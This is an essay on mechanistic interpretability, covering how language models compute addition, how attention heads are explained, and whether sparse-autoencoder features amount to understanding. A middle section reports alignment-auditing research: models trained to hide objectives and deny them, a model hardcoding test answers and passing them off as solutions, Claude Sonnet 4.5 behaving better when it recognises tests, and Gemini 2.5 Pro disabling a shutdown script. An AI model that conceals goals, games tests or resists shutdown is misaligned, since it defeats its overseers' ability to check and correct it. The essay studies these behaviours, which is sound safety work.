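If most of the heuristic neurons for addition work like this, the helix is the deeper explanation, because it shows why the heuristics involve last digits, even numbers and ranges, while the bag of heuristics only lists them. Removing the helix has a large effect, which suggests that these neurons depend on it.

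Researchers still disagree about whether the heuristics are independent. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as unrelated. If they are, researchers could damage one last-digit pattern and leave the others intact. If instead all the last-digit neurons read the same circle, rotating it by a tenth of a turn should change the last digit of every sum by 1 without affecting the range neurons. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities by removing the whole helix.

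The helix may also explain less on tasks other than addition. It did worse than a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and rounding down, and solving x − a = 0. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations and regard an earlier finding of similar waves as only a partial explanation. For multiplication and division, a list of heuristics may be the best account so far.

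### What would show that a table is the floor

One test is to hide part of the table and see whether anything predicts the hidden entries better than the base rates do. The table of athletes and their sports fails slightly, because the last token of a name gives some clue to the sport. A table for modular addition fails completely. Nanda and colleagues' network learned to answer pairs it had never trained on, which no table of its training examples could do. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because there may be a rule that nobody has tried. Researchers have good reason to believe there is no rule only when they assign the answers at random, as they can in toy models.

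A network can memorise facts even when they follow a rule, so researchers need to test the network separately. They could change one entry by editing the weights and check what else changes. In a constructed Hebbian memory, subtracting one fact's contribution from B removes that fact and disturbs the others only in proportion to how similar their keys are. If editing the entry for 6 and 9 also shifted the answers for 7 and 8 in an orderly way, the network would be using something more general than a table.

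A table that passed both tests would be the deepest explanation of the facts, but not of how the model stores them. An explanation of the storage would be complete when it predicted which names the model confuses, how much noise each entry can withstand and what happens when a given neuron is missing. Nobody can yet predict these things for Pythia's five layers, so "they look up the sport" is still a placeholder for someone who wants to know how the layers work. It is a reasonable place to stop for someone studying what later layers do with the sport, much as molecules are for neurobiologists.

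We can also ask why the table has the entries it has. Google DeepMind suggests tracing a model's answers back to the training examples that influenced them. Such an explanation ends outside the network, in texts that say, for example, that Michael Jordan played basketball.

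## Does naming an attention head's role explain it?

Names for attention heads usually describe what the heads output. GPT-2 Small's name mover heads, for example, copy a name from earlier in the text. That describes the OV circuit but not the QK circuit, which determines the name a head attends to.

Suppose a text reads "Aunt Mary met John and Ruth. Later, Aunt", and three heads have OV circuits that copy any name they attend to. The first head attends to the latest name, so it copies "Ruth". The second attends to the earliest name, and the third attends to the name that followed the current word when it appeared earlier, so both copy "Mary". If the text began "John met Aunt Mary and Ruth" instead, the second head would copy "John" and the third would still copy "Mary". "This head copies an earlier name" is true of all three heads but doesn't predict which name any of them will copy.

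*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the QK circuit already legible, because anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half. But a plot only shows where a head attends in one text. In the original text about Aunt Mary, the plots for the two heads that copy "Mary" would look the same. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) treats why a model attends to a token as a further question.

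### Both halves of an induction head

Researchers understand both circuits fairly well in induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, connected with models' ability to learn from a prompt. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". According to the standard account, the model predicts "Sally" in three steps:

1. An earlier head attends from "Sally" to the token before it and adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the vector for "Sally".
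2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's QK circuit matches "the current token is Aunt" with "the previous token was Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally".
3. The head's OV circuit copies "Sally", which raises that token's logit.

This account predicts how the head will respond to changes in the prompt. If "Jane" replaces "Sally", the head should attend to the same position and copy "Jane". If "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt", the head should stop attending to "Sally", even though its OV circuit could still copy the name. Someone who knew only that the head copies names could not predict the second result.

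The account is still incomplete when a word has had several continuations earlier in the text. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B select among these continuations in different, context-dependent ways. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Jane", two induction heads might therefore attend to different names when "Aunt" appears again.

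### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

An attribution graph traces how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. The graph's nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. Each edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, so each edge measures how much its source contributed.

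This only works if the connections are linear, and attention is not. The attention scores depend on products of query and key, and softmax, which turns the scores into proportions, is also nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the attention proportions from one run and hold them fixed. If a head gives 80% of its attention to "Sally", an edge through that head is 0.8 times the effect of its OV circuit, but the graph doesn't show why the proportion is 80%.

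A graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the Aunt Sally prompt had direct edges from "Sally" features to the prediction "Sally". It showed that the model predicted "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, but not why the model picked out that token. Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Its graph traced the answer "B" to features on tokens after that label, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

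Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that "for many prompts, this missing QK information renders attribution graphs useless".

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores by splitting them into contributions from pairs of features. If an SAE finds features uᵢ with activations aᵢ at the query position, and features vⱼ with activations bⱼ at the key position, the score before softmax is

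score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · [(Q uᵢ) · (K vⱼ)] + terms for biases and errors.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives essentially the same formula. The part in square brackets depends only on the features and the head's weights, and the activations depend on the text.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "current token is Aunt" has activation 2 at the query position and "previous token was Aunt" has activation 3 at the key position. If their coefficient is 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 to the score. Suppose a "first name" feature also has activation 1 at the key position, and its coefficient with the same query feature is 0.3. That pair adds 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.6. Sorting the pairs by how much they add shows that the match on "Aunt" accounts for most of the score.

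Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to every edge, which they call its head loading. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they use SAEs at every layer and connect features only between adjacent layers. But influence through the MLP layers is then no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the prompt under study.

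They applied the method to Aunt Sally in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They started from the prediction "Sally" and found a small set of heads that carried information from the earlier "Sally" token.
2. Feature pairs in these heads' QK circuits seemed to combine two heuristics, one for names in general and the other for names of aunts and uncles.
3. To test this, they took the heads with the highest loadings, about 3–10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" in their QK circuits only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.
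4. They then asked how "Sally" had received information about "Aunt". The heads responsible matched "first name" features at "Sally" with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the token before it.

The mechanism is less tidy than in the standard account. The match is partly on the category of aunts and uncles, and the head in step 4 attends to the previous token at least partly because that token is a title.

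In another example, the QK circuits contain the comparison that decides the answer. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads carries information from "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it does not. Yellow and banana features together raise the attention scores of the first set and lower those of the second, while red and banana features do the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. An analysis that freezes attention would miss this comparison.

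Kamath and colleagues describe their method as "somewhat brute force", and it has several limits. It explains a token's attention score, but the attention the token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 5 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 3, but 50% if that token also scores 5. The method lists the pairs for both tokens, but people still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. The Aunt Sally analysis also ignores position, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts. In the World War II example, errors in the SAEs' reconstruction hid how the model computed its "correct answer" features.

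Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for how tokens compete for attention. Their method removes signals from earlier components one at a time, recalculating the softmax each time, until attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. In sentences with an indirect object, they found that models reuse many of the same components across languages, but those components often receive signals specific to one language. A head can therefore keep the same role even when different signals cause it to attend to a token.

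### What HeadVis shows about individual heads

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for studying a head, including its attention patterns and feature pairs, across many kinds of text, and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their clearest case is an induction head that responds to rhyme. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit then makes an exact copy of the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Only the matching is fuzzy, so knowing the OV circuit alone would not distinguish this head from one that matches identical words.

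The workflow was less successful with three other heads. Earlier researchers had found that one of them measures line width by attending from one line break to another. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The feature pairs for years suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown.

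Another head helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. In other texts, it seems to match content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to use it. The features involved differ between a quiz and a dialogue, for example. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general behaviour, but they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

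They only partly understand a third head, which attends to places that don't belong with the place at the query position. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had added information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the account predicts. But when they replaced it with the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries does not fully explain the original value.

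A single head may also be the wrong thing to name. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the clearest "previous token head" gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token and also contributed to attention to punctuation and line breaks. Several other heads in the layer attended to recent tokens, and removing one query subcomponent that these heads shared greatly reduced that attention in all of them. In this model, "previous token" describes an interaction between subcomponents better than it describes a head.

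### Replacing examples with rules

Researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but such lists rarely show what would turn the feature off. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, instead derive rules for the features that an attention head outputs. They describe three types:

- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one thing appears after another, with any text in between. For example, one feature responds to "then" after "If".
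- **Absence rules** suppress a feature when a distracting token is present. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

Each rule combines the two circuits. A pair's attention score measures how strongly a query feature directs the head towards a key feature, and the key feature's value score measures how much it promotes the output. In the web-address example, "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119. For "twitter", the scores are 0.097 and −0.007. "Twitter" therefore draws attention away from "://" but contributes almost nothing to the output feature, which becomes less active. Someone who looked only at the feature's top examples would see web addresses and could easily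 miss this exception.

Friedman and colleagues tested the rules only on GPT-2 Small. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each head's output, sampled 100 features per head, and tested how well the rules predicted whether a feature was active in a given text. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions were still less accurate. Even in the first layer, over a quarter of features had absence rules. The researchers found only a few counting rules.

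The test was fairly easy because Friedman and colleagues compared the texts that activated a feature most with random texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts seldom resemble the active ones closely, so the test rarely detects a rule that is too broad. The method also assumes that the features that attract a head's attention are the ones whose content matters. This is false for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position and then outputs whether that token is an adjective.

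### When knowing the role is enough

For some purposes, a researcher needs to know only a head's tested role. Kamath and colleagues flipped the model's answer about the banana by scaling the output of a single head. This requires knowing what the head's output does, but not which feature pairs determine where it attends. Researchers also used the indirect-object circuit to predict errors, although they couldn't explain all of its heads' attention patterns.

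A head's role is reliable only on the kinds of text where researchers have tested it. Removing the line-width head to change where a model breaks lines might also change how the model handles years and long words. A QK account based on a single prompt might leave out these effects too, so testing on varied text matters as much as knowing the mechanism.

A QK account can also be too long to be useful. Friedman and colleagues' input dictionary has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. Far fewer are active in any one text, but if 100 features are active at each of two positions, one attention score still has 10,000 terms. Ameisen and colleagues had foreseen this quadratic growth. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* is an example of such an account, with tables of the strongest connections for each head. The tables show which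 features interact most strongly, but the reader still has to work out what the head does.

The list is sometimes short. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows a head in which one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that, for selected heads in Pythia, the number of terms needed to account for attention generally falls during training. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines a head that makes the correct name less likely and traces its attention mainly to three query components and one key component. Some components may have meanings the researchers have not discovered.

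The length also depends on the units. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents make only 720 pairs, though the strength of each pair varies with the head and the distance between tokens. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". This pair often connects the verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, a mistake that the label "detects 'it is'" would leave out.

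### When a list of pairs becomes an explanation

A long list of pairs can follow from a short rule, as the table for modular addition does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion ways to pair a current token with a previous one. An exact induction head favours the 50,000 pairs in which both tokens are the same, and the phrase "the same token" covers them all. For the rhyming head, researchers could infer a rule from some vowel sounds and test it on the others by calculating their coefficients directly from the weights.

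The account, whether a rule or a list, should also predict attention in new texts, including texts chosen to be difficult. "The head connects the two parts of a year" fits the examples of the line-width head, but it fails for 1990. A longer account that explained the cutoff at 1986 would be deeper.

The remaining test is whether the listed pairs are sufficient. As with a circuit, researchers can keep only those pairs and check whether the attention pattern stays the same. For example, the listed pairs might give "Sally" a score of 4 and the only other token 4.5, while the omitted terms add 2 to the score for "Sally" and nothing to the other token's. The head would then give "Sally" 82% of its attention, but the listed pairs alone would give it 38%.

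## Do features without the algorithm that uses them count as understanding?

A list of feature pairs explains an attention head only if the network uses those features. Many researchers find features, label them and use the labels without ever identifying the pairs. In modular addition, someone who knew only the features would know about the circles but not which pairs of numbers give a weak signal.

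Some researchers consider knowing a network's features, without knowing the algorithm that uses them, a useful degree of understanding. Others object that this leaves out what they wanted explained, or doubt that the features belong to the network at all.

### What people have done with features

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges methods on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a later goal. For example, researchers who want to detect the aims of future systems can hide a goal in a current model and see whether their colleagues discover it.

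The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a steering vector (a direction in the activations) for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the vector, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers knew little about how the model recognised a test or how recognising one changed its behaviour.

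Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough. An account of the algorithm would still have helped determine whether the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but important to check.

SAEs did no better than this simple vector. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have expected them to make steering against abstract concepts easier. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the same case to argue for tying research to practical tasks. Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier done the more ambitious work of reverse-engineering the modular-addition network.

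The podcast host Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 and, in his summary, described the hope that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, will help people get by when combined with other techniques. That seems a sensible standard for a monitor used alongside other safeguards, but it would not support a guarantee, because the missed concepts could include the one that mattered.

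SAEs have been most useful for finding things researchers weren't looking for. Researchers studying why language models hallucinate came across features that activate on people and places the model can recall facts about. Steering with these features made models hallucinate answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, or answer "I don't know" to easy ones. But Google DeepMind thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by building a dataset for it. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

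Even simpler methods are sometimes enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

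Google DeepMind makes the pragmatic argument that people can often reach their goals without a full explanation. This can be true even if features alone explain very little. DeepMind classifies the Sonnet work as a use of model internals for control rather than as interpretability, and regards SAEs as a way of studying representations rather than mechanisms. These practical successes are evidence that features are a form of understanding only under a definition like Sharkey and colleagues', which counts reaching practical goals as understanding.

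### Finding hidden objectives

Auditing games are a more direct test. In one, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective, and three of four teams of researchers found it. Google DeepMind considers this a real test of understanding but notes that the teams had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

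*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, describes an AI agent that played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it stuck to its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures don't show how much of the success came from features.

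In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

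With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, helped most. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the chat format. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often produced false admissions of faults, which misled the agent.

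Tools that read or alter activations worked best on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

SAEs did help in one case, with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using only chat, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with either of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

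Another model hardcoded the answers to tests when it faced an impossible programming problem, and presented the result as a real solution. The SAE found a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The feature identified the kind of text but not what the model did with it, which was the hidden behaviour, so the agent still had to guess that. This isn't decisive evidence against features, though, because agents also misread plain transcripts. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery even after reading summaries that described it directly.

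Anthropic reported a related result in 2026 from CHIVE, a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing prompts. Agents with tools that read activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This counts against the tools especially by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, because the agents had to predict what would happen if the prompt were different.

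Transcripts may not always be so informative. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to find biases that researchers had planted in models. When the agent had no internal tools, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model stated the bias in its written reasoning. A model that acted on a bias without stating it would therefore be harder to audit without such tools, and knowing its features would help more.

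### Purposes that need the algorithm

Even a perfect list of features would not be enough for some purposes. Yip and colleagues warn that interpretations without an account of the MLP layers may be unusable for detecting anomalies or guaranteeing worst-case behaviour. An explanation that gives the features before and after a layer, but not the function that connects them, leaves that function as a large set of free parameters. Ten 1,000-by-1,000 matrices applied in sequence combine into a single matrix with a million entries, but if there is a nonlinear function between them, all ten million numbers can matter.

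Suppose a monitor tracks 1,000 features, each of which has proved harmless on its own. A neuron can respond to two features together but to neither alone, as with Michael Jordan's first name and surname. The 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and the list of features doesn't rule out that one of those pairs triggers dangerous behaviour. Testing helps only with the pairs that occur in the tests.

Labels can also mislead people about what a model will do on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who had seen only photographs of caught fish might label a direction in such a model "fish" and use it successfully to steer or monitor the model. The label would fail on a photograph of a fish in the sea, and knowing how the model computes the feature would reveal this in advance.

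An experiment could measure how much knowing the algorithm helps in predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and after interventions. One group would have only transcripts, a second would also have the features, and a third would have the features and the algorithm. If the third group predicted no better than the second, the features would be enough for that purpose. Modular addition would be an easy place to start. For large language models, researchers seldom have an algorithm to give the third group, so *AuditBench* and CHIVE compare internal tools with transcripts and can't measure what the algorithm would add.

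### Whether there is an engine to find

Bushnaq makes a different complaint about features. He has no working model of how anything could talk as GPT-4 does, just as the 17th-century scholar in his comparison has no idea how the car's engine works. He wants to sketch a program that would work without an optimiser to find the numbers.

The scholar might discover that one part of the car gets hot on hills and another turns faster on the open road. He could use this to predict a few things, and he could stop the car by jamming the right part, but he still wouldn't know that burning fuel pushes pistons. Feature labels seem to leave people in a similar position. "This direction represents the subject of the sentence" is a useful fact about GPT-4, but a million such facts wouldn't be enough for anyone to build a program that can talk.

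Gross's reply, that an explanation should compress the trace rather than the blueprint, is about how to measure explanations. The writer of another reply in the same thread suspects that language models may have no key internal mechanisms, and no short program that would explain how they work. He expects that something close to what Bushnaq describes exists but would be disappointing. He thinks an extremely complex account might also exist, and that it would be illuminating to anyone who could take it all in.

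The Google DeepMind team similarly believes that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also matter for performance. It attributes the field's successes to the legible part and sees little progress on the rest. If that is right, the scholar's question has only a partial answer. He could learn about the pistons, but much of the car's motion would come from thousands of small parts with no common principle.

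Other participants wanted Bushnaq to be more precise. One asked how much performance the program could lose and how long it could be, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensible version of GPT-4, which knows far more than any person. Another would be satisfied with knowing the principles by which GPT-4 talks and using them to build a machine that could speak a toy language. A third pointed out that researchers may need to explain arbitrary parts of a model accurately before they can explain how it talks in general. This would make the engine and the blueprint harder to separate than Bushnaq suggests.

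### Small models that write stories

One participant proposed studying the question in small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Some of these models have only one or two layers and a few million parameters, yet they write childish English. One model the participants discussed, with a single layer and 21 million parameters, writes mostly grammatical sentences, but its stories are not very coherent. In one, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion in a garden when Caleb appears with a magical lake and is offered help if he eats the onion. The stories from a two-layer model are more coherent.

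These models are small enough that the attempt seems feasible, but the participants disagreed about what success would prove. One thought that simple rules and a lot of memorisation could account for much of what such a model does, since a one-layer model mainly has to store which words tend to follow which. If so, understanding it might teach us little about GPT-4. Another guessed that an automatic translation of a story model into ordinary code would fill tens or hundreds of megabytes. A program of that size would hardly be the sketch that Bushnaq wants.

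The test is still worth running if researchers fix the terms in advance. They might allow 10,000 lines of code, measure how well the program predicts the next word in new stories, and compare it with the model and with simple statistics of two- and three-word sequences. The program should also predict how the model responds when they alter its activations, because otherwise it might produce similar text using a different algorithm. If it came close to the model and clearly beat the statistics, it would show that at least childish English can be produced by an algorithm short enough to write out. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the researchers might have overlooked the right program. Parameter decomposition has made a start on a model of roughly this size, but its graphs still lack the functions that connect one component to the next.

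In 2025, OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, these weight-sparse transformers contain circuits small enough for a person to read from end to end. These circuits are good evidence that a transformer can carry out such tasks with compact algorithms, but weaker evidence about networks not trained to be sparse. An ordinary network may perform the same task in a messier way. The sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, which may be a sign that the messiness is useful.

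A researcher could test this by checking whether an algorithm found in a weight-sparse model predicts the effects of interventions on an ordinary model. If it did, researchers could discover the algorithms of ordinary models by training sparse ones. Otherwise, sparse models might still be worth using in place of ordinary ones if they became good enough. In late 2025, Google DeepMind saw no sign that methods for building interpretable models would become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

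### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even someone who wants only features has to find the right ones. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* questions whether studying a layer's activations in isolation can reveal them. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. One way to define features of the activations is as those that give the shortest description of each layer's activations. For features of the model, Apollo Research suggests the decomposition that makes the whole model's causal graph as simple as possible.

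The features found in a model's activations can differ from the features the model uses, because activations are transformed inputs, and inputs contain many patterns that a model never learned to use. Suppose a model takes two numbers as inputs, and every pair in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. Someone who studied its activations would find the curve and might think it important, although no computation in the model depends on it.

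The modular-addition network has a milder version of the problem. Someone who analyzed only its embeddings would have found six frequencies, but later parts of the network used only five.

In an example from Apollo Research, a model sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, one at a time, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can represent these inputs with four features, one for each combination, so that one is active at a time. It can also use two features for colour and two for shape, so that two are active at a time. Training for sparsity favours the four combinations, so the SAE learns "blue square" even though the model uses "blue" and "square".

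Sparsity can also favor separate features over combinations. If three features of one kind and three of another are active together, there are nine active combinations but only six separate features. In the comments on its post, Apollo Research points out that the model might still use the combinations. The features an SAE learns depend on how often things occur together in the data, but only the later layers determine what the model uses.

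The hardest case is a calculation that needs several neurons. Suppose ten neurons work together to approximate x², and the next layer uses their combined result along one direction. The other nine dimensions of their activity are by-products. A reader of the post tried this kind of network with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. One of the directions came fairly close to x², but this did not help much in interpreting the network. Another reader found that the right direction could be recovered from gradients, which provide the information missing from the activations because they measure how the output depends on each one.

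In a real layer, many such calculations would overlap. Apollo Research imagines 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 functions, each of which requires ten neurons. A method that uses only activations would find many directions related to each function, but almost certainly not the ones that matter. The top examples for each direction would still look coherent, because the direction would respond mostly to inputs for the same small task. So being able to label a feature is poor evidence that the model uses it.

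Bushnaq also suggests that the features of a model might not form one dictionary. He imagines a model with directions for 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit looks up facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction. Another determines whether an animal is a concern for someone with allergies and reads the furriness direction. If a researcher describes the activations in terms of animals, the allergy circuit has up to 1,000 small connections, and if they use attributes instead, the elephant circuit has 50. Combining the two descriptions counts everything twice.

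One reader objected that an elephant is then only a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real features. Bushnaq replied that some bundles are special because circuits read them directly, and that a graph made only of attributes would hide those circuits. He proposes finding the circuits first and then seeing which directions they read. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also argues against treating features as the basic units of a model.

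Another reader of Apollo Research's post accepted its examples but disagreed with its title. The reader argued that a layer's activations are still a good place to start looking because they contain everything the later layers need to make a prediction. I think that is fair, since the examples show how an analysis can go wrong but not how often it does.

### What researchers find when they check

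The evidence suggests that these problems are common, at least with SAEs. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs of different sizes divide up the same activations differently, and that the features of one SAE can often be broken down further. For example, a feature for Einstein could be split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. No SAE size gave a set of features they could call basic. The features can still be accurate, but someone who wants to know how the network itself divides up the activations needs a particular set.

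*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs failed to recover the known features in synthetic data, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. On real activations, simple, partly random baselines matched fully trained SAEs in standard evaluations (0.73 versus 0.72 in a test of causal editing). Success in these evaluations therefore doesn't show that a trained SAE has found the model's features, since the tests may be too easy.

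The method used to find features can also introduce mistakes. *Priors in Time* (2025) traces the sparsity assumption in SAEs to a technique for analysing images as combinations of independent components. A language model's activations at successive positions in a text are not independent, so a method that treats them as independent can give misleading features.

SAEs also leave a lot out, though the usual scores make this easy to miss. Many papers report the share of a model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A participant in the discussion of Bushnaq's comments gave an example in which the original model has a loss of 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and deleting the activations raises it to 13. The SAE scores (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, but an increase from 2 to 3 is enormous for a language model. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the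 leading SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line shows how finding an algorithm can change what researchers think the features are. In text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters it has written on the current line. Researchers found many separate features, each active for a different range of counts. These turned out to be points along a single curve in the activations, which attention heads transform to compare the count with the line width.

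In a simplified version, the curve is a circle, and each character moves the point along it by 2 degrees. After 75 characters the point is at 150 degrees, while a line width of 80 is at 160 degrees. If a head rotates the first point by 10 degrees, the two match exactly when five characters remain, and the same rotation works for any other width. Describing this with 20 features for the count and 20 for the width would take a list of up to 400 pairs, and the list would not show that one rotation produces them all.

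Both sides can use this result. The separate features were accurate but incomplete, and they led the researchers to the curve. But anyone who stopped at the features would have thought that the model had dozens of detectors, when it was representing one quantity. Apollo Research had described almost this situation in general terms, and mentions that an SAE splits token position in GPT-2 Small into separate features in the same way. The account of the line-breaking heads was also incomplete, since Luger and colleagues later found that one of them also connects the parts of years and long words.

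### Whether features can come first

Modular addition is some evidence that people can identify features correctly before they have the right algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' finding of circles held up even when later researchers concluded that the network did not use the clock algorithm. However, besides studying activations, Nanda and colleagues checked which frequencies appeared in the outputs and what happened when they removed those frequencies. They therefore knew a good deal about how the network used the circles, even though they were wrong about one step.

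The disagreement may therefore be about how much of the algorithm researchers need to know to recognise a feature. They could test this on networks whose algorithms they had built by hand, comparing a method for finding features that uses only the activations with one that also uses the gradients from later layers and one that uses the weights. The networks should include Apollo Research's awkward cases, such as patterns in the data that the network ignores and calculations spread over several neurons. Synthetic data with known features, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, can't replace this test, because a network may not use every feature of its data.

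Nobody knows the correct features of a large language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. They could still train several dictionaries on the same activations, use each one to predict the effects of new interventions, and see whether the dictionaries that predict better also agree with each other. Agreement would be evidence that the model has a particular set of features and that people can find it without first knowing the algorithm. If dictionaries that disagreed predicted equally well, researchers would have to look at how later layers use the activations to tell which of them, if any, describes the model.
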